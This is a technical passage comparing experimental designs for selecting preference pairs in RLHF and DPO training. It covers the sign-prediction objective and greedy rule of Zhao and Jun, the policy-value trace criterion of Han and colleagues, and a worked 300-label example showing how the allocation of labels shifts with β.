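Predicting every preference correctly is impractical in a large pool. Suppose the reward differences of 24,000 pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The smallest difference will typically be around 0.0001, and settling that pair by direct comparison would take more than a billion labels. Mason and colleagues allow a tolerance, so that points very close to the threshold may be placed on either side of it. Zhao and Jun's guarantee has no tolerance, so a developer with a real pool would have to add one or stop when the budget runs out.

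### How close the design is to the best possible

To get every sign right, a method must collect enough labels to rule out all the sets of weights that would reverse at least one pair. This is slow when the wrong weights predict nearly the same answers as the true ones. Zhao and Jun measure the difference between those predictions with the KL divergence. They obtain a quantity T such that any reliable method needs at least T log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, and then prove that

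ρ ≤ κT/8,

where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) in the pool, much as in APO's bound. The main term of their guarantee is thus within a factor of κ/8 of the lower bound, apart from logarithms and constants. If no reward difference exceeds 3, the factor is at most 2.8. If the largest difference is 6, it is about 51. "Near-optimal" is therefore a fair description only for pools in which no response is overwhelmingly better than its rival, and it doesn't cover the cost of the warm-up.

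### The greedy rule and uncertainty sampling

Zhao and Jun also propose a much simpler method for a fixed label budget. At each step it labels the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated margin|.

This is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. The value is negative if the interval already does. The rule requires no optimisation over designs and no advance knowledge of p(1 − p). Consider three pairs:

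| Interval for the reward difference | Half-width | Estimated margin | Half-width minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

APO would label the top pair because it has the widest interval, even though its order is already clear. The greedy rule picks the middle pair. This rule has the form of the "straddle" heuristic for finding where a function crosses a threshold. Mason and colleagues trace that heuristic to Bryan and colleagues in 2005.

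Uncertainty sampling, a popular rule, would choose the bottom pair. It labels the pair whose estimated margin is closest to zero, and so whose predicted preference is closest to 50/50. The rule ignores the width of the interval, so it treats an estimate of 0.05 the same whether it is based on two labels or two thousand.

Uncertainty sampling is nevertheless closely connected to the sign objective. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, show that its updates approximately follow the gradient of a smoothed version of the error rate, the share of examples a model classifies wrongly. Ordinary training follows the gradient of the logistic loss. The error rate can have many local minima, which helps explain why uncertainty sampling reaches different weights from different starting points. Those weights are sometimes better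 than the ones from training on all the data.

Uncertainty sampling is still a common baseline in preference training. *CoAct* (2026), for instance, compares its method with labeling the pairs whose order the model is least certain about. Oh and colleagues also call the method they tested uncertainty-based, but it selects prompts on which the policy's responses vary widely and then takes the pairs with the *largest* implied reward difference. Their negative result is therefore weak evidence about uncertainty sampling in the usual sense.

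### One small margin among many large ones

Zhao and Jun compare their greedy rule with APO's on a problem with k features, in which each pair differs by one unit of a single feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. No pair carries information about any other.

Settling a pair with margin m takes a number of labels proportional to 1/m², so the last pair takes about 1/ε² labels and each of the others takes a constant number. APO's rule equalises the interval widths, so it spreads its labels almost evenly and keeps labelling all k pairs until the last one is settled. This takes about k/ε² labels in total. The greedy rule stops labelling each easy pair as soon as its interval excludes zero, so it uses about k + 1/ε² labels in total, up to logarithmic factors.

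With 20 features and ε = 0.1, the equal-width allocation needs about 40,000 labels to bring every margin to two standard errors from zero, and the greedy allocation needs about 2,000. The greedy allocation needs fewer only because the margins are unequal. If all 20 weights were 0.1, both would need the same number.

About 1,600 of the 2,000 labels go to the last pair, on which people split 52.5% to 47.5%. The sign objective counts a mistake on that pair as heavily as any other, although such a mistake would hardly change the value of a policy.

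### Experiments

The main test of the greedy rule uses Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Zhao and Jun computed features with a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained only a linear reward on those features. Each method chose pairs in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 random splits. The baselines were random selection, uncertainty sampling, APO, a greedy D-optimal rule, and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose lower confidence limit is below a threshold.

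The greedy rule had the highest accuracy on held-out human preferences. The D-optimal rule did well at first and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up by the end. This pattern fits the greedy formula. Early on, the intervals are wide and the half-width dominates, as in D-optimal selection. Later the intervals narrow, and the estimated margin has more influence. Zhao and Jun attribute the D-optimal rule's slowdown to its not using the labels, but their formula for the rule includes the estimated p(1 − p), which depends on the labels. An earlier version of the paper also covers UltraFeedback, where the greedy rule led throughout, and Nectar, where uncertainty sampling caught up in the later stages.

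These data are a weak test of the theory about near-ties. Each pair has one fixed human label, so no method can query a close pair repeatedly. The held-out labels are also noisy, so on pairs that split people 52.5% to 47.5%, a model that predicts the majority preference scores only five percentage points higher than one that predicts the opposite. The gain in accuracy probably comes mostly from pairs with clearer preferences.

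Zhao and Jun also checked whether the reward models could pick good responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated eight responses, and each reward model chose one. Two stronger reward models, Skywork with 8 billion parameters and INF-ORM with 70 billion, acted as judges and scored the choices. The comparison uses relative improvement:

100 × (greedy score − baseline score) / (baseline score − score of a random response).

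The greedy rule outperformed all five baselines on average, with both judges and at all three label budgets. Its lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over the D-optimal rule, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The percentage improvements can be misleading because they are relative to the baseline's gain over a random response, which can be small. If a random response scores 10, an improvement from 12 to 12.2 is 10%, but one from 10.2 to 10.4 is 100%.

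The round-based algorithm has been tested only in a simulation, with 100 pairs and 15 features. Sixty pairs have large margins. The other 40 have margins below 0.1 and very short feature vectors, which all point in the same direction except for the part that determines the margin. A practical version settled more pairs than any baseline, both at about 10,000 labels and at 20,000. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it concentrated on the 40 close pairs and learned little about the other directions. A pair counted as settled when its estimated margin exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which is nearly the quantity the algorithm is built to optimise. The budgets also amount to 100 or 200 labels per pair, far more than preference datasets usually have.

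### Every sign or only the top choice

Zhao and Jun object that regret, as Das and colleagues define it, ignores the order of the lower-ranked responses. They also object that it depends only on the worst prompt, and that the guarantees built on it are worst-case rates that don't reflect how easy a particular pool is. These last two features aren't inherent in regret. Roy and colleagues average it over prompts, and the bound of Ji and colleagues improves as the gap between responses grows. The best-of-8 test measures the quality of the top choice, so the greedy rule's results there suggest that aiming to predict every sign correctly need not sacrifice the top choice.

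The argument for getting finer distinctions right is stronger when the reward model will be used to train a policy. A policy trained with a KL penalty gives some probability to every response, so the order of the lower-ranked ones has some effect. But the size of each reward difference also matters. Multiplying every fitted reward by ten keeps the sign of every difference but produces a very different policy. The earlier fit that ordered three responses correctly but exaggerated the top response's advantage had a similar problem.

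Zhao and Jun did not train any policies. They leave open how a reward model's performance affects the language model aligned with it, and suggest that future work design an objective for the overall goal of RLHF.

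## Choosing comparisons for the value of the final policy

Han and colleagues develop the kind of objective that Zhao and Jun leave to future work. They sample the pool of responses from the reference policy and look for the design D whose DPO policy has the highest expected J, and therefore the smallest expected optimality gap.

Nobody can search for that design directly, because testing each candidate would take a round of labelling and a training run. Han and colleagues instead approximate the gap with a quantity that a designer can compute before labelling any pairs. They express the gap as a distance between policies, relate that distance to errors in the policy's weights, and relate those errors to the design.

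### The gap as a KL divergence

The closed form of the optimal policy gives its log-probabilities:

log π⋆(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

KL(π ‖ π⋆) is the average of log π − log π⋆ over responses drawn from π. Substituting the line above gives

KL(π ‖ π⋆) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r(x, y)]/β + log Z(x).

Multiplying by β and rearranging turns this into a formula for J:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆).

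The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π = π⋆. Therefore

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π⋆),

averaged over prompts. This is exact, and it holds for any policy, however a developer trained it.

### Which errors cost value

Take a linear policy, whose log-probabilities are θᵀφ(x, y) minus a normalising term. Let θ⋆ be the weights of the optimal policy and Δ the error in the trained weights. The KL divergence is smallest at Δ = 0, so its slope there is zero, and a small error has only a quadratic effect:

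gap ≈ (β/2) Δᵀ I Δ.

The matrix I is the Fisher information of the policy, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the response probabilities. For a linear policy, it is the covariance of the features of responses drawn from the optimal policy, computed for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. If those responses vary a lot along some direction, an error in that direction shifts probability between them and lowers the policy's value. An error along a direction in which the responses are all alike changes their scores equally, so it doesn't affect the value.

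The gap is quadratic in the error in the weights, so halving the error cuts the gap to about a quarter, while the 2ε bound from the section on precise rewards only halves.

The approximation is accurate for small reward errors but not for large ones, as the earlier prompt with true rewards of 2, 1.8 and 0 shows. For the fit that swapped the two best responses, the true gap is 0.019 and the formula gives 0.018. If the fitted reward for the worst response is off by 5 in either direction, the formula gives 0.81, but the true gap is 0.07 when the reward is too low and 2.17 when it is too high. A design based on the formula can therefore underestimate the risk from a bad response that the labels barely cover, because a few misleading labels could make that response look excellent.

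### From labels to errors

For a linear policy, DPO is a logistic regression in which one label contributes β²p(1 − p)d dᵀ to the information about θ. After n labels, the error Δ has a covariance of about M(D)⁻¹/(β²n), where M(D) is the average information per label from the section on precise rewards. Averaging the quadratic formula over such errors gives

expected gap ≈ tr(I M(D)⁻¹) / (2βn).

The trace multiplies the uncertainty in each direction by its importance to the policy and adds up the results.

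Han and colleagues leave out the factor p(1 − p), as Scheid and Mukherjee and their colleagues do. They replace M(D) with the design covariance Σ_D, which for a linear policy is β² times the unweighted matrix V(D). For a neural network, the gradient of DPO's implied reward difference takes the place of βd. Σ_D is large in directions along which the chosen pairs differ a lot, and zero in directions along which they never differ. The criterion is then

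minimise over D: tr(I Σ_D⁻¹).

The trace criterion is closely related to G-optimality, which minimises the largest value of dᵀV(D)⁻¹d over the pairs in the pool. For a linear policy, tr(I V(D)⁻¹) is half the average of dᵀV(D)⁻¹d over pairs drawn from the optimal policy, so the trace criterion minimises this average instead of the maximum over the pool. Statisticians call a design that minimises average prediction variance I-optimal.

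The same connection limits how much the trace criterion can improve on a D-optimal design. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a D-optimal design keeps dᵀV(D)⁻¹d at or below k, the number of features, for every pair in the pool. If the pool contains all the responses the policy can give, and the labels are close to coin flips, the expected gap is at most about k/(βn), where n is the number of labels. With 20 features, β = 0.1 and 5,000 labels, this bound is 0.04. A D-optimal design already shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/n, so the trace criterion can only improve the constant.

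The improvement is largest when some directions matter much more than others. Return to the pool in which each pair differs by one unit of one of ten features, and seven features only separate bad responses from worse ones. Suppose the optimal policy's responses have a hundredth of the variance on each of those seven that they have on each of the other three, and that the features are uncorrelated. The trace is smallest when each feature's share of the labels is proportional to the square root of its importance:

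| Label shares | Each of the three important features | Each of the seven others | Labels needed for the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (D-optimal) | 10% | 10% | 2,240 |
| Proportional to importance | 33% | 0.3% | 2,240 |
| Trace criterion | 27% | 2.7% | 1,000 |

Labelling in proportion to importance is no better here than ignoring importance, because it leaves the seven minor features so uncertain that their small losses add up. The trace criterion still gives them 19% of the budget, compared with 70% under the D-optimal design.

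### What the bounds establish

The approximation above is the usual one for large samples. Han and colleagues also prove bounds for a finite number of labels. Once n is large enough, the gap of the DPO policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C tr(I Σ_D⁻¹)/n.

The lower bound applies to every method of training a policy of this form from the labels, not only DPO. The expected gap, averaged over a prior distribution of possible θ⋆, is at least β/(2n) times the average of the same trace. The proof measures the distance between policies instead of weights, because very different neural network weights can produce the same policy. It then applies the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the Cramér-Rao bound on the precision of estimates.

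Han and colleagues describe the bounds as matching, in the sense that both contain the same trace and the same 1/n, but the constants differ greatly. C grows with the number of learnable directions divided by δ. For linear policies, the proof makes the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound at least 16/δ times the number of these directions. With ten directions and 95% confidence, the ratio is at least 3,200. One design could therefore have half the trace of another and still train the worse policy without violating either bound. The large-sample approximation is a better reason to minimise a trace, but it retains the factor p(1 − p).

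### Designing before the answer is available

The criterion is circular because the matrix I depends on the optimal policy, which depends on the true rewards that the labels are meant to help us learn. Leaving out p(1 − p) removes one source of circularity and, for a linear policy, leaves only I to guess. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) draws the same distinction, for a different kind of preference question, between criteria based on Fisher information, which require an estimate of the unknown parameters, and the unweighted Σ_D, which doesn't.

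Han and colleagues use the reference policy's weights θ₀ as a guess for θ⋆, replacing θ⋆ with θ₀ everywhere in the criterion. They prove that if θ⋆ is within some radius of θ₀, the trace of this plug-in design is at most a constant factor times the smallest possible trace, and that this factor approaches 1 as the distance between θ⋆ and θ₀ shrinks.

The radius in the proof is only about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for one prompt with eight responses whose scores lie between −1 and 1. The constants are surely much more conservative than necessary, so the theorem is better read as a qualitative statement that the plug-in design works when the optimal policy is close to the reference than as a test a developer could apply.

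For a linear policy, θ⋆ − θ₀ equals the reward weights divided by β, so the optimal policy is close to the reference policy when β is large relative to the rewards. But there is then little to learn, because the reference policy's gap is only about the variance of the rewards divided by 2β, or 0.05 if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and β is 10. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that, in a related problem, the reference policy may already be accurate enough without any data if the regularisation is strong enough. At the other extreme, Han and colleagues' largest experiment uses β = 0.1. With a reward difference of 1.6, the figure implied by the agreement between InstructGPT's annotators, the optimal policy would multiply the reference policy's odds of choosing the better response over the worse one by exp(16), or about nine million.

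A small example gives a better idea of the loss. Half the prompts have two responses whose rewards differ by 3, and the other half have two equally good responses. Each kind of prompt has its own feature, and the reference policy gives every response 50%. The table compares designs by the large-sample formula, with p(1 − p) included:

| Design | Share on clear-cut prompts, β = 1 | Labels needed (best = 1) | Share on clear-cut prompts, β = 0.5 | Labels needed (best = 1) |
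|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, with p(1 − p) | 50% | 1.00 | 19% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, without p(1 − p) | 30% | 1.19 | 9% | 1.12 |
| Plug-in | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.39 |

With β = 1, the plug-in design happens to be optimal, and it beats the design that uses the true rewards but leaves out p(1 − p). On the clear-cut prompts, the optimal policy gives the better response 95% probability, so small errors there matter less, which reduces the number of labels needed. But each label there is also less informative, which increases the number needed. The plug-in design accounts for neither effect, and the two cancel. With β = 0.5 they don't cancel, and the plug-in design needs 39% more labels than the optimal design.

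### The assumptions and real language models

The theorems take for granted that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss. They also rest on six numbered assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Realisability | Some setting of the weights produces exactly the optimal policy | Approximate at best |
| Smoothness | Scores and their derivatives are bounded | Plausible, with very large constants |
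| Feature separation | The responses to every prompt differ in every learnable direction | Fails |
| Coverage | The chosen pairs together differ in every learnable direction | Fails when there are fewer pairs than directions |
| Unique best fit | With unlimited labels, only one setting of the weights minimises the DPO loss | Fails, since networks have many equivalent settings |
| Smooth prior (lower bound only) | The optimal weights come from a smooth distribution | Mostly a technical condition |

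The feature separation assumption fails for any model with many features, because eight responses to a prompt can differ from one another in at most seven independent directions, and two responses in only one. It also fails in Han and colleagues' linear simulation, where the responses to any one prompt differ in at most four of the eight learnable directions. However, the proofs use the assumption only to show that I has no zero directions, and for that it is enough if the responses to all the prompts together are diverse.

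The number of labels required is a more serious problem. Even for linear policies, the upper bound applies only when the number of labels n is larger than 8m log(2m/δ), where m is the number of learnable directions. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 8,700 labels for 128 directions and about 85,000 for 1,000 directions. One of the experiments below has up to 1,000 directions but only 175 labels.

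The problem may also not require coverage of every direction. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) studies the same kind of gap when the data come from the reference policy. In that setting, it is necessary and sufficient for learning that the data cover the responses the optimal policy would give, which is a weaker condition. Plain DPO may still need coverage of every direction. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) points out that pessimism protects against poor coverage in the setting of Zhu and colleagues, while regularised RLHF and DPO remain vulnerable to it.

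Han and colleagues acknowledge that several of these conditions may hold only approximately for large language models. Their experiments therefore have to show whether the criterion still helps when the theory doesn't strictly apply.

### Simulations with known rewards

The simplest simulation has a single set of responses, each with its own parameter. The reference policy strongly favours some of them, and the true rewards are close together. Han and colleagues compare four designs: the trace design computed from the true rewards, the plug-in design, uniform sampling of pairs, and a heuristic that samples responses from the reference policy. They train a DPO policy on the labels from each design and compute its true gap.

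The plug-in design and the design that used the true rewards had nearly identical gaps, much smaller than those of the other two methods. Uniform sampling improved with more labels but remained behind. The heuristic did poorly and hardly improved. The table with ten features suggests that this is because sampling in proportion to probability leaves rare responses almost unlabelled, and a rare response with an inflated score can greatly reduce the final policy's value.

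This test is favourable to the plug-in design. When rewards are close together, the optimal policy stays near the reference policy and the two possible labels for each comparison are nearly equally likely, so using θ₀ or leaving out p(1 − p) does little harm.

In the next simulation, each prompt and each response has a vector of features, and the policy's score also depends on products of prompt and response features. The reference policy is again concentrated on a few responses. At all budgets, the plug-in design stayed close to the design that uses the true rewards. Uniform sampling was less efficient at small budgets, and the heuristic again did poorly.

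Han and colleagues then used this linear setting for their only comparison with rival designs. The pool is the earlier one of 24,000 pairs, and there are 12 features, four of which describe only the prompt and cancel within every pair. The trace design had the smallest average gap at every budget they tried:

| Rival design | Reduction in the gap | Extra labels the rival would need |
|---|---|---|
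| Dope | 4–44% | 4–79% |
| ActiveDPO, one batch | 58–61% | 138–156% |

The last column assumes that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The comparison with Dope is more informative than the one with ActiveDPO. For pairs, Dope is a D-optimal design without the factor p(1 − p), so the main difference from the trace design is that Dope does not account for what matters to the policy. ActiveDPO normally updates its choices as labels arrive, and it loses that advantage when restricted to one batch. The averages come from only five randomly generated problems, each repeated 20 times. At the low end of the range, the trace design's advantage over Dope is too small to matter in practice.

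### Experiments with language models

To apply the criterion to a language model, Han and colleagues use the model's last hidden state after each response as that response's features. They fit a linear function of these features to the reference model's log-probabilities and estimate I from this linear approximation of the reference policy. They minimise the trace with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which ODPO also uses, adding a small constant to the matrix so that it always has an inverse. DPO then trains all the model's weights, so the design is based on a much simpler model than the one that learns from the labels.

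The two film-review experiments use GPT-2-large, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. In one, the design chooses 175 of 1,000 prompts, and in the other it chooses one pair from the eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Han and colleagues trained policies with seven values of β between 0.05 and 5 and compared the reward each achieved for a given divergence from the reference policy. They repeated the process 30 times for the choice of prompts and 80 times for the choice of responses, generating new responses and a new design each time. The trace design had the better trade-off between reward and divergence in both experiments.

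The baselines were the first 175 prompts in the pool and the first two responses to each prompt. The eight responses are independent samples, so taking the first two amounts to picking a pair at random. The experiments therefore show that the trace design can beat arbitrary selection with a very small budget, but not whether a D-optimal design would have done just as well.

The largest experiment uses Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the language model Pythia-2.8B. The pool has 160,800 pairs already labelled by people, and the design uses 128 features. Han and colleagues trained one policy on pairs drawn from the trace design and another on the first pairs in the pool. For 500 test prompts, GPT-4.1 judged whether each policy's response was better than the one the human annotator had preferred. The policy trained on pairs from the trace design had the higher win rate at all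 three sampling temperatures, whether it was trained on 80,400 or 96,480 pairs. A win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about two percentage points.

These budgets are too large for the experiment to show much about saving labels. The smaller budget is half the pool, so the two training sets would share about half their pairs if the design's choices were unrelated to the order of the data. An optimal design for 128 features needs at most about 8,300 distinct pairs, many of them labelled repeatedly. Here each pair could appear only once, so an optimal design could do without roughly nine in ten of the selected pairs.

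The gain might also come from selecting easier pairs rather than from the matrix I. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* treats a reward model's scores as the true rewards and measures how much the two responses in each pair differ in reward. Training on the easier pairs, which have larger differences, consistently gave better results than training on harder ones, both for reward models and for DPO. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. A design computed without rewards can't select easy pairs directly, but the trace design favours pairs whose features differ a lot. If such pairs also tend to differ more in reward, it would pick easier pairs than arbitrary selection does. A D-optimal design also favours large feature differences, so including one in these experiments would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

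### Earlier guarantees for the policy

Han and colleagues believe their work is the first to apply offline experimental design to choosing comparisons with a criterion "directly tied to downstream policy performance". Whether they are right depends on how broadly one reads the claim.

Earlier work established guarantees for the final policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) lists several, beginning with Zhu and colleagues in 2023, and some of them cover the KL-regularised objective. Nika and colleagues bounded the regularised gap of DPO. Apart from a term that comes from their own regularisation, their bound is of order k/(βn), multiplied by a factor that grows when the data cover some direction poorly. The trace formula depends on β and n in the same way. However, they take the dataset as given and don't consider which pairs to label.

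Earlier work also includes designs with a guarantee for the resulting choices. Scheid and colleagues bound ODPO's regret, and Das and colleagues bound APO's. But regret doesn't include the KL penalty, and both designs aim to estimate rewards precisely. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) combines regularised RLHF with an E-optimal design, which maximises the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like V(D). That design improves the estimate in whichever direction the data cover worst, even if errors in that direction wouldn't lower the policy's value.

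PILAF (Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the policy's objective, but it changes how the model generates responses, not which pairs from a fixed pool people label. The claim to be first therefore holds in a narrow sense, because Han and colleagues seem to be the first to choose pairs from a fixed pool by weighting the uncertainty in each direction according to its effect on the KL-regularised value of the policy. The best evidence that the weighting itself helps is the comparison with Dope on five simulated problems.

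## A worked example: 300 labels under four objectives

An invented example shows how the allocation of labels depends on the objective. Three prompts, A, B and C, are equally common, and each has two responses. The developer has a budget of 300 labels, and β is 0.5. Each prompt has its own parameter, the reward difference between its two responses, so a label on one prompt provides no information about the others. Each prompt can stand for a class of similar prompts, since nobody would buy 100 labels for a single prompt in practice.

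| Prompt | Reward difference | Chance that people prefer the better response (p) | Probability of the better response, reference policy | Probability of the better response, optimal policy (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 50% | 98% |
| C | 1 | 73% | 12% | 50% |

The two responses to prompt A are nearly tied, while one response to prompt B is clearly better. On prompt C, the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, with log-odds of −2 for the better one. The optimal policy adds the reward difference divided by β, which is 2, to those log-odds, giving even odds.

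Two numbers per prompt determine all four designs. The information in one label is w = p(1 − p), which is 0.248 for A, 0.105 for B and 0.197 for C. The sensitivity of the policy is s = q(1 − q), which is 0.240 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.250 for C. B's sensitivity is small because the optimal policy almost always gives the better response to that prompt.

### Four ways to divide the labels

With n labels on a prompt, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about 1/√(nw). An error of e shifts the policy's log-odds by e/β, and by the quadratic approximation it costs s e²/(2β) in value. Averaging over the labels and the three prompts gives

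gap ≈ (1/(6β)) × the sum of s/(wn) over the prompts.

For a fixed total, this sum is smallest when n is proportional to √(s/w). The other objectives lead to equally simple rules, where m is the reward difference:

| Design | Labels in proportion to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 1 (equal split) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| G-optimal | 1/w | 65 | 153 | 82 |
| Sign objective | 1/(wm²) | 279 | 7 | 14 |
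| Policy objective | √(s/w) | 117 | 49 | 134 |

The G-optimal design favours B, where each label is least informative. The sign objective assigns 93% of the labels to the near-tie. The policy objective assigns the most labels to C, where the optimal policy is evenly balanced and so most easily changed.

Each design does best on its own measure:

| Design | Volume of confidence region (D-optimal = 1) | Largest standard error | Chance of ranking A correctly | Approximate optimality gap |
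|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 1.00 | 0.31 | 84% | 0.0080 |
| G-optimal | 1.11 | 0.25 | 79% | 0.0105 |
| Sign objective | 6.05 | 1.17 | 95% | 0.039 |
| Policy objective | 1.14 | 0.44 | 86% | 0.0071 |

Prompt A is the hardest to rank under every design. The chance of ranking all three prompts correctly is 91% with the sign objective, 86% with the policy objective, 84% with the equal split and 79% with the G-optimal design.

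The sign objective's gap is more than five times the policy objective's, and most of it comes from C. With 14 labels, the standard error of C's reward difference is 0.60. If the estimate is 2 instead of 1, the ranking is still correct, but the trained policy gives the better response 88% of the time instead of 50%, and the gap on that prompt is 0.164. An estimate of −0.2 for A reverses the ranking, but the gap on A is only 0.039.

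The policy loses value on C because the extra reward is smaller than the KL penalty. A developer who treats β as a training convenience and cares only about reward would not count this as a loss.

The equal split is only slightly worse than the design chosen under the policy objective, needing about 341 labels to reach the gap that design reaches with 300. A developer who chose the D-optimal design here would waste some money, but much less than one who aimed for correct rankings and then trained a policy with β = 0.5.

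### How β changes the choice

The first three designs don't depend on β. The policy objective does, because β determines how far the optimal policy moves from the reference policy:

| β | Optimal policy's probability of the better response (A, B, C) | Labels under the policy objective (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52%, 73%, 18% | 93, 127, 80 |
| 1 | 55%, 88%, 27% | 100, 100, 100 |
| 0.5 | 60%, 98%, 50% | 117, 49, 134 |
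| 0.25 | 69%, over 99.9%, 88% | 162, 10, 128 |
| 0.1 | 88%, over 99.9%, over 99.9% | 282, 0, 18 |

At β = 1 the policy objective gives the D-optimal design, because s happens to equal w on every prompt. At β = 0.1 its design is close to that of the sign objective, with 94% of the labels on A. The optimal policy then puts almost all its probability on one answer for B and C, so modest errors there make no difference. A is the only prompt where it still gives more than one answer a substantial probability.

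The disagreement between the two objectives therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises the policy. A correct ranking is nearly enough when the KL penalty is weak, but not when it is strong.

DPO fits reward differences on the Bradley-Terry scale, so published values of β can be compared with those in the table. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of training on several kinds of preference in sequence, uses 0.3 throughout. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched for the best value between 0.005 and 1. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) usually used 0.05, but one 70-billion-parameter model trained at that setting collapsed into counting or repeating itself, and the researchers raised β to 0.2. Values in common use cover most of the range over which the policy objective's allocation changes from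 nearly equal to nearly all on A, so a developer who hasn't chosen β can't know which allocation to use.

### Where the formula fails

The allocation of 282, 0 and 18 labels should not be taken literally. The formula assigns B 0.06 of a label, which rounds to zero. With no labels on B, DPO leaves the policy at the reference policy's 50% chance of giving the better response, while the optimal policy would give it almost every time. The resulting policy falls 0.93 short of the optimal policy on B, which adds 0.31 to the average shortfall over the three prompts. The coverage assumption in Han and colleagues' theorem rules out such a design for this reason.

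Because the example is so small, one can check the formula by averaging the true gap over every possible set of labels:

| Design | β = 0.5, formula | β = 0.5, true average | β = 0.1, formula | β = 0.1, true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.0080 | 0.0078 | 0.0071 | 0.008 |
| Sign objective | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.0027 | 0.026 |
| Policy objective | 0.0071 | 0.0070 | 0.0027 | 0.33 |

At β = 0.5 the formula is accurate enough to compare designs. Its accuracy for the sign objective is partly luck, because it underestimates the loss on B by about a third and overestimates the loss on C by more than a quarter, and these errors partly cancel. At β = 0.1 it ranks the designs in the wrong order, and the design it ranks best is about 40 times worse than an equal split.

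The formula holds only for small errors, and at β = 0.1 an error of 1 in a reward difference shifts the log-odds by 10. With 14 labels on C, the fitted ranking has a few per cent chance of being wrong, and the policy then puts almost all its probability on the worse response. A less extreme allocation, such as 210 labels for A, 20 for B and 70 for C, has a true average gap of about 0.005. The best design at β = 0.1 therefore favours the near-tie but also needs enough labels on the other prompts to make a serious mistake very unlikely.

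Very small label counts cause trouble at any β. Under the sign objective, there is a 41% chance that all seven labels on B agree. The fitted reward difference is then infinite, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy approaches 100% on the winning response. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that β can slow the approach to such a degenerate solution but can't change the solution itself. This does little harm on B, where the optimal policy is at 98%, but it would do more on C, where the optimal policy is at 50%. The same paper notes that real datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair, so a flexible enough model could fit every label in this way. Developers usually stop training long before that.

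Theory for related problems also suggests that small β is a different regime. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the gap can shrink in proportion to 1/n because the KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a learner that tries one of K options in each of T rounds and sees a noisy reward. When β is above about √(K/T), the total gap over all rounds grows only with the square of log T, up to other logarithms. Below that value, the penalty has little effect and the total grows roughly as √(KT), as it does without a penalty. With two options and 100 rounds, the threshold is a β of about 0.14. Their learner sees rewards instead of comparisons, so this number is only a rough guide here, but it falls between the two values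 in the table above.

### Planning without the true differences

All of these calculations use the true reward differences, which the labels are meant to estimate. Only the equal split can be computed without them, and only because each prompt has its own parameter. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) covers the more common case in which several options share a set of comparisons. In that case, even the D-optimal design depends on the unknown parameters, and in the paper's simulations an equal split becomes less efficient, on average, as the options become more unequal.

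How much does the policy objective lose if the designer has to guess? At β = 0.5, the approximate gaps are:

| What the designer assumes | A | B | C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True differences | 117 | 49 | 134 | 0.0071 |
| True differences, but w omitted | 131 | 35 | 134 | 0.0072 |
| Every difference is 1 | 85 | 85 | 130 | 0.0077 |
| Every difference is 0 | 113 | 113 | 74 | 0.0091 |

The second row is the published trace criterion of Han and colleagues, whose proof replaces w with constant bounds. Leaving out w barely worsens the result here. The last row is their plug-in design, which uses the reference policy in place of the optimal one. It does worse than the equal split because it gives C too few labels. The reference policy gives C's better response only 12% of the time, so C looks like a prompt on which the policy is already fairly settled, but the optimal policy gives that response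 50% of the time. The crude guess that every difference is 1 does better because it accounts for the policy changing.

Instead of guessing, a designer can run a pilot round, as Zhao and Jun do at the start of their round-based algorithm. But a small pilot leaves near-ties uncertain. After 20 labels on A, the standard error is 0.45, more than twice the true difference. If the estimate were one standard error too high, at 0.65, and the other two estimates were correct, the sign objective would cut A's share of the budget from 93% to 58%, while the policy objective would cut it only from 39% to 36%. A sign design therefore needs further rounds to correct its early mistakes, but at this β a policy design can be settled after a rough pilot with little loss.

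### When prompts share parameters

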